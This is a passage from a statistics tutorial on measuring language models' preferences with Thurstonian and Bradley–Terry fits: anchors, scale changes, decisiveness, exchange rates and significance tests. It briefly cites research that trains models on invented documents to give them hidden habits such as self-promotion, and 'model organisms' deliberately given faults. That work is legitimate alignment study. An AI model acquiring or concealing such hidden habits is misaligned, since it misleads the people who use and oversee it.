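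Even with many items, the choice of pairs affects how well the noise can be estimated. A pair with equal utilities gives a choice rate of 50% whatever the noise, so it carries no information about σ. A pair 0.25 units apart carries about a sixteenth as much information as a pair 1.5 units apart. Adaptive selection favors closely matched pairs, which improves the utility estimates but worsens the noise estimates. A researcher who wants separate noise levels should therefore include some pairs with expected choice rates of around 90% or 95%.

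In one of Cattelan's simulations, 100 judges compared four items, and maximum likelihood estimated a utility more precisely than a variance. Across the simulated data sets, the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.31 for a utility whose true value was 1, and 1.75 for a variance whose true value was 4. A faster approximate method overestimated the same variance, giving an average estimate of 5.34.

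A poorly determined noise level can distort the utilities as well. Suppose X wins about 69% of the time against every other item, good or bad. A utility of 5 with a σ of 10 fits this fairly well, and a utility of 50 with a σ of 100 fits it even better. X would then have by far the highest utility, although some other item might win 90% of its comparisons. Separate noise levels can also give the likelihood several peaks, so it's wise to run the fit from several starting points.

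When each item has few answers, it is safer to use one shared σ. A compromise is to estimate a separate σ for each item but penalize values far from the average, so that an item gets an unusual σ only if the choices involving it are strong evidence for one.

### When one item always wins

If A beats B in all 20 trials and there are no other items, the likelihood is Φ(μA − μB)^20. It equals 3% when A leads by 1 unit, 63% at 2 units, 97% at 3 and 99.9% at 4. It keeps rising as the lead grows, so the maximum likelihood estimate of the lead is infinite. A fitting program will stop at some large number that depends on its stopping rule. The data set no upper limit on the lead, but they do set a lower one, because a lead of less than about 1.1 units would produce 20 wins out of 20 less than 5% of the time.

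Even when one item always beats another, the estimated gap between their utilities stays finite if other comparisons limit it. Suppose A always beats B, but B sometimes beats C and C sometimes beats A. A very large gap between A and B would make at least one of those last two results almost impossible, so it would fit the data poorly.

The Bradley–Terry model has a unique finite estimate exactly when a chain of choices leads from every item to every other, where the language model has picked each item in the chain over the next at least once. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* gives this condition and credits it to a 1957 paper by Ford. The same condition works for a Thurstonian model with equal noise.

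The condition can fail even if every item has both won and lost. For example, the language model might prefer each of ten gifts to each of ten disasters in every trial. The gifts sometimes beat one another, and so do the disasters, but no arrow leads from a disaster to a gift. The utilities of the ten gifts can then rise together without limit. This could easily happen with items that range from kayaks to asteroid strikes.

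*Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) uses a simpler test that guarantees a finite estimate. The comparisons must link all the items, and in every compared pair, each item must have beaten the other at least once. Most language model data would fail this test, though its estimate could still be finite. In Autenrieth's study, for example, GPT-5.1 gave the same answer in all ten trials for 74% of the pairs. Checking the arrows directly is better, and standard graph software can do it.

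Ten unanimous answers are also weak evidence of how strong a preference is. A true choice rate of 95% produces them 60% of the time, and a rate of 99% produces them 90% of the time. Autenrieth's lowest item, portraying Western culture as superior, has a utility of −9.65, while the next-lowest has −6.89. The item probably belongs near the bottom, but the size of that gap may depend on very few answers.

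One remedy is a prior, which specifies in advance which utilities are plausible and so pulls extreme estimates toward the center. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017), which covers Thurstone's Case V, found in its experiments that a prior favoring finite distances was important. The estimates still depend on the choice of prior and the number of trials. If A beats B in 20 trials out of 20, a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1 on each utility gives A a lead of 2.0 units, while a standard deviation of 2 gives 2.5. With the narrower prior, 40 wins out of 40 give a lead of 2.3, so a condition with more answers per pair can seem to show a stronger preference.

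Penalties work similarly, by lowering the log-likelihood when the utilities become extreme. Cattelan mentions a penalty Mease developed to handle players who win every match, and a method by Firth that reduces the bias of maximum likelihood and keeps the estimates finite.

A prior or a penalty compensates for missing information, but the researcher can instead collect that information by using more closely matched pairs. In the gifts and disasters example, the researcher could add minor losses, or gifts with a serious drawback, until the language model's choices overlap. The new items then have to appear in every condition.

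### Linking all the items

The comparisons must also form a connected network, in which a chain of compared pairs links any two items. If the language model compares A only with B, and C only with D, adding 5 to the utilities of both A and B changes no predicted choice, so the data can't show whether A is better than C. Cattelan notes that, for the same reason, two studies can be combined only if they share at least one item. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) explains that a connected network is necessary but not sufficient for a finite estimate in the Bradley–Terry model. Whether one exists also depends on the results of the comparisons.

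If only a few comparisons link two sets of items, the estimated distance between the sets is imprecise. Suppose a single pair links two sets of 50 items, and the language model has compared that pair 20 times. The distance between the sets then has a standard error of at least 0.28 units, however many choices the researcher collects within each set. With 25 such pairs, the standard error could fall to about 0.06. Vojnović and Yun prove that the accuracy of the estimates depends on how well the comparisons connect the items, as measured by algebraic connectivity. This measure is zero when the network splits into separate parts and small when only a few comparisons connect the parts.

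Adaptive selection can weaken the network by pairing items mostly with close neighbors. The distance from the best item to the worst is then the sum of many small steps, and the errors in those steps add up. The initial random pairs in Mazeika and colleagues' procedure help prevent this because some connect items that are far apart.

### Predicting choices left out of the fit

A fitting program returns utilities for any table that meets these conditions, even if the language model picked its answers at random. To test whether the utilities mean anything, the researcher can leave some pairs out of the fit and use the utilities to predict the model's answers to them. The researcher needs to leave out every answer for those pairs, in both orders and all repetitions, because any answers that remain in the fit would reveal the result.

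In the example with A, B and C, fitting the utilities without the comparison of A with C puts A ahead of C by 0.909 units, the sum of the other two z-scores. This gap predicts that A will beat C 82% of the time, and A won 85% of their 20 trials.

Most studies report only how often the fitted utilities predict which item the model prefers. Mazeika and colleagues reduced each held-out choice rate to a preference for one item and checked whether that item had the higher utility. Across their 23 language models, accuracy rose steadily with scale. They concluded that larger models have more coherent preferences, in the sense that a single set of utilities accounts for more of their choices.

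Some of that increase in accuracy could come from larger models having stronger preferences, even if those preferences fit a single scale no better. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models are more decisive, and winners are easier to predict when preferences are strong. If a pair's true choice rate is 55%, the favorite wins a majority of 20 trials only 59% of the time and ties 16% of the time, so even someone who knew the true utilities would often seem to be wrong. At a true rate of 84%, the favorite almost always wins the majority. One could separate the two explanations by comparing large and small models on pairs with similar choice rates.

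Accuracy also depends on which pairs the researcher tests. Autenrieth reports 92.79% accuracy for GPT-5.1, but this covers all 10,296 pairs, including those used to fit the utilities. The fitted utilities mispredicted 742 pairs, fewer than the 1,018 on which GPT-5.1 split its answers evenly, so the score must count some ties as correct. Accuracy would probably be much lower on a test set of closely matched pairs.

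The accuracy a fit needs depends on how the utilities will be used. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) required 85% accuracy on held-out pairs, and all 28 of its fits passed. Its main experiment compared outcomes from the top and bottom thirds of each ranking, which requires only a roughly correct order. Measuring how far a preference has moved also requires correct distances between utilities, and accuracy at predicting winners can't establish those.

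| Utilities of A, B and C | A over B | B over C | A over C | Winners predicted | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.520, −0.046, −0.474 | 71% | 67% | 84% | 3 of 3 | 0.56 |
| A tenth as large | 52% | 52% | 54% | 3 of 3 | 0.67 |
| Ten times as large | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 3 of 3 | 5.9 |

The fits in all three rows predict every winner correctly, because the predicted winner depends only on which utility is higher. The last column is the log loss, the average of −log(p) over the 60 answers, where p is the probability that the fit gave to the answer that occurred. Lower is better, and guessing 50% every time scores 0.69. Log loss is higher when the distances between utilities are wrong, especially when they make the fit overconfident.

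### Comparing predicted and observed rates

To see where a fit goes wrong, which a single score doesn't show, the researcher can group the held-out pairs by predicted choice rate and compare each group's predictions with the language model's choices. Among pairs with a predicted rate of about 70%, the favored option should win about 70% of the trials. A single pair with 20 trials is too noisy for this check because its observed rate has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. For a group of 100 such pairs, the standard error is about 1 point.

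If the observed rates are closer to 50% than the predicted ones in every group, the fitted utilities are too spread out. If the two agree near 50% but the observed rates level off well below 100%, the fit may need the term α for random picking. Splitting the results by the order in which the options were shown reveals whether β accounts for the position effect.

The same comparison, made for each item, helps to decide whether all items can share one σ. Under an equal-noise fit, an item with unusually high noise has observed rates closer to 50% than predicted, against both better and worse items. If only a few items show this pattern, each can have its own σ while the rest share one. The extra parameters are worth keeping only if they lower the log loss on held-out pairs.

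Some errors can also remain whatever the values of σ, α and β. Chawla and colleagues found that several rankings together predicted language models' choices better than one ranking did, so a fitted model can predict most winners correctly and still get some distances between utilities wrong.

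## Estimating the direction and size of a change

Suppose the language model from the three-item example faces the same choices in a second condition, inside a news article, again with 20 trials per pair.

| Pair | Wins in 20, first condition | Wins in 20, second condition | z-score, first | z-score, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 14 | 8 | 0.524 | −0.253 |
| B over C | 13 | 15 | 0.385 | 0.674 |
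| A over C | 17 | 13 | 1.036 | 0.385 |

Least squares, with utilities that again sum to zero, gives 0.044 for A, 0.309 for B and −0.353 for C. In the first condition the utilities were 0.520 for A, −0.046 for B and −0.474 for C. B now has a higher utility than A, and the difference between them has moved by 0.83 units in B's favor.

The A–B choices alone would give a change of 0.78. The fitted change is slightly larger because the fit also uses the comparisons with C. Relative to C, A fell by 0.65 units and B rose by 0.29, which implies a change of 0.94 between A and B. The fit gives two thirds of the weight to the direct comparison and one third to the indirect comparison through C.

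### Which item moved

An item's shift, δ, is its utility in the second condition minus its utility in the first. The shifts depend on what the researcher holds fixed:

| Held fixed | Shift of A | Shift of B | Shift of C | Change in A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the utilities | −0.476 | +0.355 | +0.121 | −0.831 |
| C | −0.597 | +0.234 | 0 | −0.831 |
| B | −0.831 | 0 | −0.234 | −0.831 |
| A | 0 | +0.831 | +0.597 | −0.831 |

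C rises in the first row, stays the same in the second and falls in the third. All four rows predict exactly the same choices, so collecting more choices would not help to decide between the rows. Thurstone's Case V is a Fechner model, which means that the chance of choosing x over y depends only on the difference between their utilities. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), which tests models of random choice, traces this property to Gustav Fechner's work of 1860.

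The choices can therefore show that the difference between A and B changed by 0.83 units, but not that A fell. A claim that A fell by 0.60 units is incomplete unless it includes the anchor, as in "A fell by 0.60 units relative to C." Making the utilities sum to zero doesn't remove the need for an anchor, because the average of all the items then becomes the anchor.

With more items, one description often looks more natural. Suppose A loses 0.8 units against each of 49 other items, and the differences among those 49 stay the same. The choices are equally consistent with A falling by 0.8 and with the other 49 items all rising by 0.8. Most people would say that A fell. The alternative sounds far-fetched for most items, but less so if A is "nothing changes" and the second condition makes every kind of change more attractive.

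### Choosing an anchor

The researcher needs a reason, independent of the choice data, to think that the anchor means the same thing in both conditions and that the change of condition doesn't affect its appeal. Any error in the anchor's estimated utility also enters the estimated shift of every other item, so the anchor should appear in many comparisons, including plenty in which the language model doesn't always choose the same item.

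Trhlik and colleagues used a "no change" anchor, which makes the utilities easy to read because a positive utility means that the language model prefers the outcome to nothing happening. They decided against standardizing the utilities within each context because each context's baseline would then be its own mean, and a real shift could be confused with a movement of that mean.

This could happen with their item list. Of the 50 outcomes, 14 concern human life, each either averting a death or adding a year of healthy life in one of seven world regions. If all 14 became one unit more attractive in a Reddit post, the mean of the 50 would rise by 0.28. After centering, the other 36 outcomes would each appear to fall by 0.28, although they had not changed.

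A single anchor has the opposite weakness. Trhlik and colleagues report that Mistral Small 4 strongly disfavored the status quo when it was writing a Reddit post. Suppose the utility of "no change" fell by 0.8 units in that setting and all other utilities stayed the same. With "no change" as the anchor, the other 49 outcomes would all appear to rise by 0.8. With centered utilities, "no change" would appear to fall by 0.78 and the others to rise by less than 0.02, which is much closer to the truth.

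It therefore makes sense to compute the shifts both ways. If nearly every item moves by a similar amount in the same direction, the anchor has probably moved. Another option is to align the two conditions so that the median shift is zero. This gives the right answer in both examples and works as long as fewer than half of the items have moved.

A stable rank does not guarantee that an item is a good anchor, because an item far from its neighbors can move by a unit or more without changing places with any of them. In their study of countries, for example, Trhlik and colleagues measured distances from Saudi Arabia because it was among the most consistently placed.

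Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, chose an anchor that language models might find attractive in its own right. They trained copies of the language model Qwen3-32B on invented documents about the people who use AI. One set described users as mostly out to exploit others, and the three other sets described them as helpful to others, as pursuing their own legitimate goals, or as simply wanting a task done. The conditions here are differently trained copies of one model, so the weights differ as well, but the arithmetic is the same.

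Each copy then chose between two tasks and had to carry out the one it picked. Each task would benefit the user, a third party, the language model itself or nobody. The copies could also opt out. Kumar and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model with terms for position and for how tedious the task was, and fixed the utility of opting out at zero.

By this measure, all four kinds of training lowered the utility of every kind of task. Either the tasks had become less attractive or opting out had become more attractive, and the choices fit both explanations equally well. Opting out may have become more attractive because further training on documents of any kind makes a language model less inclined to do assigned work.

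Kumar and colleagues also report differences that don't involve opting out. The original language model preferred helping the user to helping a third party by 1.57, while the copy trained on exploitative users preferred it by only 0.15. On the logistic scale, these are choice rates of 83% and 54%. This is the stronger result because it doesn't depend on whether the appeal of opting out changed.

### One model for both conditions

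A joint model fits the two conditions together. Each item has a utility μ in the first condition and a shift δ that applies in the second:

First condition: P(x over y) = Φ(μx − μy)

Second condition: P(x over y) = Φ((μx + δx) − (μy + δy)).

For the anchor, both μ and δ are zero. The probit regression described earlier needs a second set of columns, which repeat the +1 and −1 for trials in the second condition and are zero for trials in the first. The coefficients of the new columns are the shifts. Each condition also needs its own intercept for the position effect.

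If every item except the anchor has its own shift, the joint model gives exactly the same estimates as two separate fits with the same anchor. With 50 items, both approaches estimate 49 utilities for each condition, and the choices in one condition don't affect the estimates for the other. The joint model produces the shifts and their standard errors directly, which saves some arithmetic, but its main advantage is that the researcher can restrict the shifts.

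In the three-item example, the simplest restriction is that only A moved, so δB and δC are zero. The estimated difference between B and C, using data from both conditions, is then 0.55. A's estimated shift is −0.71, halfway between its change relative to B (−0.83) and its change relative to C (−0.60).

| Pair | First condition, observed | Only A moved | Only B moved | Second condition, observed | Only A moved | Only B moved |
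|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 69% | 66% | 40% | 42% | 45% |
| B over C | 65% | 71% | 61% | 75% | 71% | 79% |
| A over C | 85% | 85% | 76% | 65% | 63% | 76% |

The model in which only A moved comes within 6 percentage points of every observed rate. The model in which only B moved misses the A–C rate by about 10 points in each condition, because it keeps that rate the same in both. With so few trials, this is only mild evidence for the first model. Like the rest of the evidence here, it is only about differences. It suggests that the difference between B and C stayed about the same, which would also be true if B and C had both risen by 0.71 while A stayed put.

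Restrictions are more useful with long lists of items. A researcher who wants to know whether Reddit posts change the value a model places on human life could estimate one shift shared by all 14 human-life outcomes in the Trhlik list. This pools the evidence from hundreds of pairs into one number but hides any differences between regions.

The researcher can add a penalty that pulls every shift towards zero, instead of deciding in advance which items move. This keeps poorly supported shifts small but also understates real ones. The form of the penalty also determines the anchor. With a penalty on the square of each shift, the shifts in the best fit average zero, while a penalty on their absolute size gives a median shift of zero and tends to attribute the change to a few items.

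### When the whole scale shrinks

So far the noise has been the same in both conditions. Suppose three items have utilities of +2, 0 and −2, with the middle one as the anchor. If the noise doubles and nothing else changes, the language model picks the top item over the anchor in 84% of trials instead of 98%, and the bottom item in 16% instead of 2%. A fit with the usual unit then gives utilities of +1, 0 and −1.

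This change of scale makes the best item appear to lose a unit and the worst appear to gain one. If the best item were a cure for Alzheimer's disease and the worst a nuclear war, the language model would seem to have become less keen on the cure and less opposed to the war.

The anchor can't reveal this, because half of zero is still zero. One anchor fixes only the zero of the scale, and fixing the unit takes a second one. Thermometers have the same problem, which is why the Celsius scale was built on both the freezing and the boiling point of water. If the researcher also holds the top item at +2, every utility in the second condition has to be doubled, and the bottom item returns to −2. In general, with anchors p and q,

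corrected utility of x = (new μx − new μp) × (old μq − old μp) / (new μq − new μp).

The result uses the scale of the first condition, with p at zero.

This correction assumes that the gap between the two anchors really stayed the same. If all the preferences weakened, the correction would erase that change too, because it looks the same as extra noise. So the researcher again needs an outside reason to trust the anchors.

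The gap should also be wide, because its relative error affects every corrected utility. An error of 0.1 units in the gap changes the results by 20% if the gap is 0.5, but by only 5% if it is 2. A very wide gap brings back the problem of unanimous choices, so nuclear war and mass extinction would make poor anchors, even though they stayed near the bottom of the ranking in every context that Trhlik and colleagues tested.

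In the joint model, a scale change is a factor k that multiplies every difference in the second condition:

P(x over y) = Φ(k × [(μx + δx) − (μy + δy)]).

If the noise doubles, k is 0.5. If only one item has a shift of zero, the data can't determine k, because the other shifts can compensate for any value of k. The data can determine k if two items with different utilities have shifts of zero, which again amounts to having two anchors.

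*Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) uses an equivalent formula that divides the utility difference by λ, which represents the difficulty of the choice. This is useful for language models because a longer or stranger prompt could make the same choice harder without changing what the language model prefers. Difficulty can also vary from pair to pair. *Is Complexity the Problem?* describes moderate utility models, in which each pair has its own denominator. If a condition makes some pairs much harder than others, no single scaling factor will correct the utilities.

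### Checking for a scale change

A simple check is to plot each item's new utility against its old one and fit a straight line. Most points lie along a line with a slope of 1 if a few items moved and the scale stayed the same, or 0.5 if the scale shrank by half. The choice of anchor doesn't matter, because adding a constant to all the new utilities moves the line up or down but doesn't change its slope.

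In the next example the noise doubles and one item, number 2, also loses 1.6 units.

| Item | Old utility | New utility | Apparent shift | Actual shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | −0.3 | −1.3 | −1.6 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −1.0 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | +1.0 | 0 |

Subtracting the old utilities from the new ones alone would show four shifts, three of them false, and would underestimate the real one. On the plot, four points lie on a line with a slope of 0.5, and item 2 lies 0.8 below it. Dividing 0.8 by the slope gives item 2's true loss of 1.6.

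Ordinary least squares would give a slope of 0.42, because item 2 pulls the line towards it. Minimizing the absolute errors instead of the squared errors gives 0.5, so this method is safer when a few items may have moved a long way.

Sampling error can also produce a slope below 1. If it accounts for a tenth of the variance in the old utilities, least squares gives a slope of about 0.9 even when nothing has changed. Regressing the old utilities on the new ones helps distinguish sampling error from a real change in scale. This slope is about 2 if the scale has halved, but below 1 if sampling error is the only cause.

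The differences that Kumar and colleagues report allow a rough version of the same check.

| Preference | Original language model | Copy trained on exploitative users | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| User over third party | 1.57 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| User over itself | 2.82 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| User over no one | 2.94 | 1.40 | 0.48 |
| Third party over no one | 1.37 | 1.25 | 0.91 |
| Itself over no one | 0.12 | 0.50 | 4.2 |

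The last two rows follow from the first three by subtraction. A pure scale change would multiply every difference by the same factor. Here, the preference for helping a third party over no one hardly changed, while the preference for helping the user over a third party almost disappeared. Noisier choices could explain only part of this result. The training seems to have reduced the appeal of helping users in particular.

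### Decisiveness

Decisiveness is the mean of |2P − 1| over all pairs. It needs no anchor and does not depend on which item in a pair the model prefers. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* uses it to distinguish a change in what a language model prefers after training, which the researcher may have intended, from a loss of consistency, which is a form of damage.

Training finished chat models on invented documents to give them a hidden habit, such as self-promotion, made them less decisive. On average, decisiveness fell from 65.3% to 33.4% for Qwen3-14B and from 84.8% to 41.6% for Llama-3.3-70B. Another method trains an earlier version of the model, from before it learned to act as an assistant, and adds the resulting change in weights to the finished model. With this method, decisiveness fell less, to 44.5% for Qwen and 73.3% for Llama.

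These percentages are not proportional to the scale of the utilities. If the utilities follow a bell curve,

decisiveness = (2/π) × arctan(τ),

where τ is the standard deviation of the utility difference between two randomly chosen items. For Qwen3-14B, the drop from 65.3% to 33.4% then means that τ fell from 1.65 to 0.58, so the scale shrank to about 35% of its original size. For Llama-3.3-70B it shrank to about 19%. A fall from 90% to 80% halves the scale, whereas a fall from 50% to 40% shrinks it by only 27%.

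In *your model organisms might be fried*, a 2026 research note, a team at Arcadia Alignment tested language models that other researchers had deliberately given some fault in order to study it. Almost all of them were much less decisive than the models they were made from. Many had also become considerably worse at following instructions, so some of the lost decisiveness could come from careless or random answers rather than weaker preferences. The utilities of such a model will probably differ in scale from those of its original, so it makes sense to check for a scale change before interpreting any single shift.

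Decisiveness can fall for reasons other than a scale change. In the three-item example, it falls from 0.48 to 0.34 mainly because A, which was well ahead, moved closer to the other two items. A stronger position effect also lowers decisiveness if the researcher averages the two orders.

The number of trials also affects decisiveness if the researcher calculates it from raw choice rates. A language model that picks at random will rarely split 20 answers exactly 10–10, so its decisiveness will average 0.18. With ten answers per pair, it will average 0.25. A condition with fewer trials can therefore seem more decisive. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* reduces this problem by using the fitted model's predicted choice rates, which draw on all of an item's comparisons.

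*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) measures the strength of preferences as the average distance of the choice rates from 50%, which is half the decisiveness. Across 20 language models, this strength correlated with general capability, at 0.51 on a set of Quora questions and 0.55 on a set of professional tasks. So a difference in decisiveness between two language models may partly reflect a difference in capability.

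### Utility units and percentage points

The common ways to express the size of a change differ in what affects them.

| Measure | Depends on the choice of zero? | Changes if all noise doubles? |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of one item | Yes | Yes |
| Difference between two utilities | No | Yes |
| Choice rate for a pair | No | Yes |
| Rank | No | No |
| Ratio of two utilities | Yes | No |
| Exchange rate from fitted curves | No | No |

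Utility differences are the natural measure for a Thurstonian model, because a change of one unit means the same thing wherever the items started. A change of 0.83 units is hard to interpret intuitively, though, so it helps to convert it into choice rates. For A and B, the fitted choice rate falls from 71% to 40%.

A change in percentage points depends on the starting rate, and noise makes such changes even harder to compare. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* shows that more noise can make choices either less or more responsive to a change in utility. Suppose x gains half a unit of utility. If x and y started level, x's choice rate rises by 19 percentage points with normal noise and by 10 with doubled noise. If x started 2 units ahead, its choice rate rises by less than 2 points with normal noise and by 5 with doubled noise. In the second case, the extra noise puts the starting rate further below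 100%, so it has more room to rise.

Some studies report the share of its comparisons that an item wins. In the example, A's win rate falls from 78% to 53%, a drop of 25 points. This measure needs no fitted model, but it depends on the other items in the set. If they all had much lower utility than A, A would still win nearly every comparison after the same loss of utility, and its win rate would barely change.

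The correlation between the old and new utilities, which Mazeika and colleagues also used to compare translations of the questions, is a poor measure of the size of a change. It is unaffected by a change of scale, and it falls only slightly when one item's utility changes. If 500 utilities have a standard deviation of 1 and only one item, of average utility, moves by 2 units, the correlation is still 0.996.

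### Exchange rates

An exchange rate is the amount of one good that a language model values as much as a given amount of another. Researchers have used the term for two different calculations.

Mazeika and colleagues asked about several quantities of each good, such as different numbers of lives saved in each country. For each good they fitted a curve

U = a ln N + b,

where N is the quantity. The logarithm means that going from 1 to 10 lives adds as much utility as going from 10 to 100. They dropped goods for which the curve fitted badly. Two quantities are worth the same when their curves give the same utility, so the amount of Y that matches a given amount of X is

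N_Y = exp((a_X ln N_X + b_X − b_Y) / a_Y).

If both curves have a slope a of 0.5, and b is 1.15 higher for X, one unit of X is worth exp(1.15/0.5) ≈ 10 units of Y. "Utility Engineering" reports roughly this rate for GPT-4o, with one life in Japan worth about 10 lives in the United States.

Adding a constant to every utility raises b_X and b_Y equally and leaves the rate the same. Doubling the noise halves a and b for both goods, which also leaves the rate the same. Such rates are therefore attractive for comparing conditions, since they need no anchor and a scale change doesn't affect them.

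Flat utility curves turn small changes in utility into large changes in the exchange rate. When a curve is flat, quantity has little effect on the language model's utility, so it takes much more of a good to make up for a small loss. With slopes of 0.5, a shift of 0.35 units in b doubles the rate, and with slopes of 0.25 the same shift quadruples it. A large change in an exchange rate may therefore correspond to a modest change in the choices.

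If the slopes differ, the rate depends on the quantity. Suppose X has a slope of 0.5, Y has a slope of 0.25, and b is the same for both. Then one unit of X is worth one of Y, 10 units of X are worth 100 of Y, and 100 are worth 10,000. A study that compares conditions has to keep the quantity fixed and should report whether a or b changed.

Trhlik and colleagues instead calculated a rate for outcomes A and B by dividing their utilities, |μA/μB|, with the utility of "no change" set to zero. They then compared the largest and smallest values of this rate across the five contexts. This method needs only one quantity of each good, and rescaling the utilities does not change the ratio. But the ratio does not give the amount of B that the language model would accept in place of A. On a curve with a slope of 0.5, if saving one life has a utility of 1.0, saving 100 lives has a utility of 3.3, so the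 ratio is 3.3 although the quantities differ by a factor of 100.

The ratio also depends on where the zero is. If A and B have utilities of 1.0 and 0.5, the ratio is 2. If the anchor became half a unit less attractive while A and B stayed the same, their utilities relative to the anchor would be 1.5 and 1.0 and the ratio would be 1.5, even though the language model would choose between A and B as before.

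The ratio becomes extremely unstable when the utility in its denominator is near zero. If A has a utility of 1.0 and B has 0.10, the ratio is 10. If B's utility then falls to 0.04, the ratio rises to 25. Yet the rate at which B beats "no change" falls only from 54% to 52%, a difference that would be hard to detect with any realistic number of trials. This instability probably helps to explain why a few of the ratios in the study changed so much. The largest changes were with Mistral Small 4, where the ratio for one pair in twenty changed by a factor of more than 150.

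Taking the absolute value also hides changes of sign. If B's utility goes from +0.10 to −0.10, the ratio stays at 10, although the language model has gone from slightly preferring B to slightly preferring no change.

Trhlik and colleagues also calculated rates with one fixed denominator, the utility of receiving $1 million or $100 million. This avoids the instability as long as the utility of the money stays well above zero in every context. For other pairs, the difference in utility is safer. If A's utility stays at 1.00 while B's falls from 0.10 to 0.04, the difference grows from 0.90 to 0.96.

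## Testing whether a change is more than noise

In the worked example, the language model picked A over B in 14 of 20 trials at baseline and in 8 of 20 inside the news article. This apparent reversal could be noise. A model that picked A 55% of the time in both conditions would produce a gap of six or more wins in about 8% of such experiments.

### The standard error of a reversal

With n trials, a choice rate p has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 10.2 percentage points for 14 wins in 20 and 11.0 for 8 in 20. The height of the bell curve at the matching z-score is how fast the choice rate rises with utility, so dividing the standard error by that height converts it to units of utility. The heights are 0.348 and 0.386, so the two z-scores have standard errors of 0.29 and 0.28. The errors are independent, so the change has a standard error of √(0.29² + 0.28²) = 0.41.

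| Choices used | Change in A − B | Standard error | z | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B pair only | −0.78 | 0.41 | −1.9 | −1.58 to +0.02 |
| All three pairs | −0.83 | 0.34 | −2.4 | −1.50 to −0.16 |
| All three pairs, 80 choices each, same rates | −0.83 | 0.17 | −4.9 | −1.16 to −0.50 |

The A–B choices alone don't quite rule out no change at the usual 5% level. Adding the two pairs that involve C does rule it out, because they provide indirect evidence about A and B. This indirect evidence has twice the variance of the direct evidence because it combines the errors of two comparisons. Averaging the two, with a weight of two thirds on the direct evidence and one third on the indirect, cuts the variance by a third and the standard error by about 18% compared with using the direct evidence alone.

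The gain grows with the number of items. If a researcher compares every pair among m items equally often, and all the pairs are close, the variance of a fitted difference is 2/m times the variance of an estimate from that pair's choices alone. With 50 items and 20 choices per pair, the standard error of a change falls from 0.40 to 0.08.

The fit, however, assumes that all the choices come from a single scale. If the news article changes only the direct choice between A and B, by −0.9 units, and leaves both items' choices against C alone, the fit gives a change of −0.6 between A and B. It also wrongly shows A losing 0.3 units to C and B gaining 0.3. Collecting more choices would make these estimates more precise but would not correct them.

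A small experiment can hardly test the assumption, because with 20 choices per pair, chance alone could easily make the direct and indirect routes from A to C disagree by half a unit. Makur and Singh (2025) showed in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* that when a test covers every pair, the smallest departure from the model it can detect, measured in choice rates, is proportional to 1/√(mk), where m is the number of items and k is the number of comparisons per pair.

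### How many choices to collect

Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of choices, so halving a standard error takes four times as many choices. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) turns this into a planning rule that the smallest change a study will detect 80% of the time, with a two-sided test at the 5% level, is 2.8 standard errors. For a 90% chance of detection, the change must be 1.16 times as large.

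For a single pair with choice rates near 50%, the variance of the estimated change is about π/n, where n is the number of choices per condition. Detecting a change of δ units takes roughly 25/δ² choices in each condition. If every pair among m items is compared, this takes about 50/(mδ²) choices per pair in each condition.

| Change to detect | One pair | 10 items, every pair | 50 items, every pair |
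|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 25 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 20 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 400 | 80 | 16 |

These counts are minimums, because lopsided pairs carry less information. If the items' utilities have a standard deviation of 1, the average pair carries roughly 60% as much information as an even one, so the counts should be about 1.6 times as large. Running a pilot and taking the standard error from the fit is safer. The standard error in the worked example is 0.34, so the smallest detectable change is 0.95 units. To detect a change of 0.5, the researcher would need (0.95/0.5)² = 3.6 times as many choices, or about 73 per pair.

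Precision also depends on the starting rate. As the rate moves away from 50%, its standard error shrinks, but the standard error of the corresponding utility difference grows. With 20 choices, a rate of 95% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, against 11 for a rate of 50%. In units of utility, the errors are 0.47 and 0.28. Kaplan measured how often language models gave safe answers. The smallest drop Kaplan could detect was about 3 points in a model that started near 95%, but 6.5 to 11 points in models that started at 85% or 63%. Converting those rates into utilities would make the first model the hardest to measure. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* likewise found that confidence intervals widen as items get further apart.

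A result that isn't significant may not rule out a large change. In the example, B gained 0.23 units on C, with a standard error of 0.35, which is no evidence of a change. Kaplan suggests reporting the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. Here that range is ±0.80, so the data are compatible with a change between B and C almost as large as the one between A and B.

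### Shared or separate utilities

A researcher can use a likelihood-ratio test to check whether two sets of utilities explain the choices better than one set by more than chance would allow. The researcher fits the joint model twice, first with every shift set to zero and then with the shifts free. Each condition keeps its own position effect in both fits. The test statistic is twice the gain in log-likelihood. If the utilities have not changed and the sample is large, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each free shift.

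In the three-item example, the log-likelihood is −74.46 with shared utilities and −71.31 with separate ones, so the statistic is 6.3. The test has two degrees of freedom because one item serves as the anchor and the other two are free to shift. A value at least this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

A test with fewer free parameters is more sensitive to the change they describe. The model in which only A moved has one free shift and a statistic of 5.8, which gives a p-value of 0.016. That p-value is valid only if the researcher chose to test A before looking at the data. A model that gives each of the three pairs its own choice rate in each condition drops the single-scale assumption. Its statistic is only slightly higher, at 6.4, but it has three degrees of freedom, so the p-value is 0.096.

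A change in scale can produce a significant result even if no item moved relative to the others. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* found losses of decisiveness that would easily be large enough to do this. To distinguish a change in scale from relative movement, we can add the scale factor k to the model with shared utilities and test the free shifts against that model. This second test has one fewer degree of freedom.

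### Twenty samples of one wording

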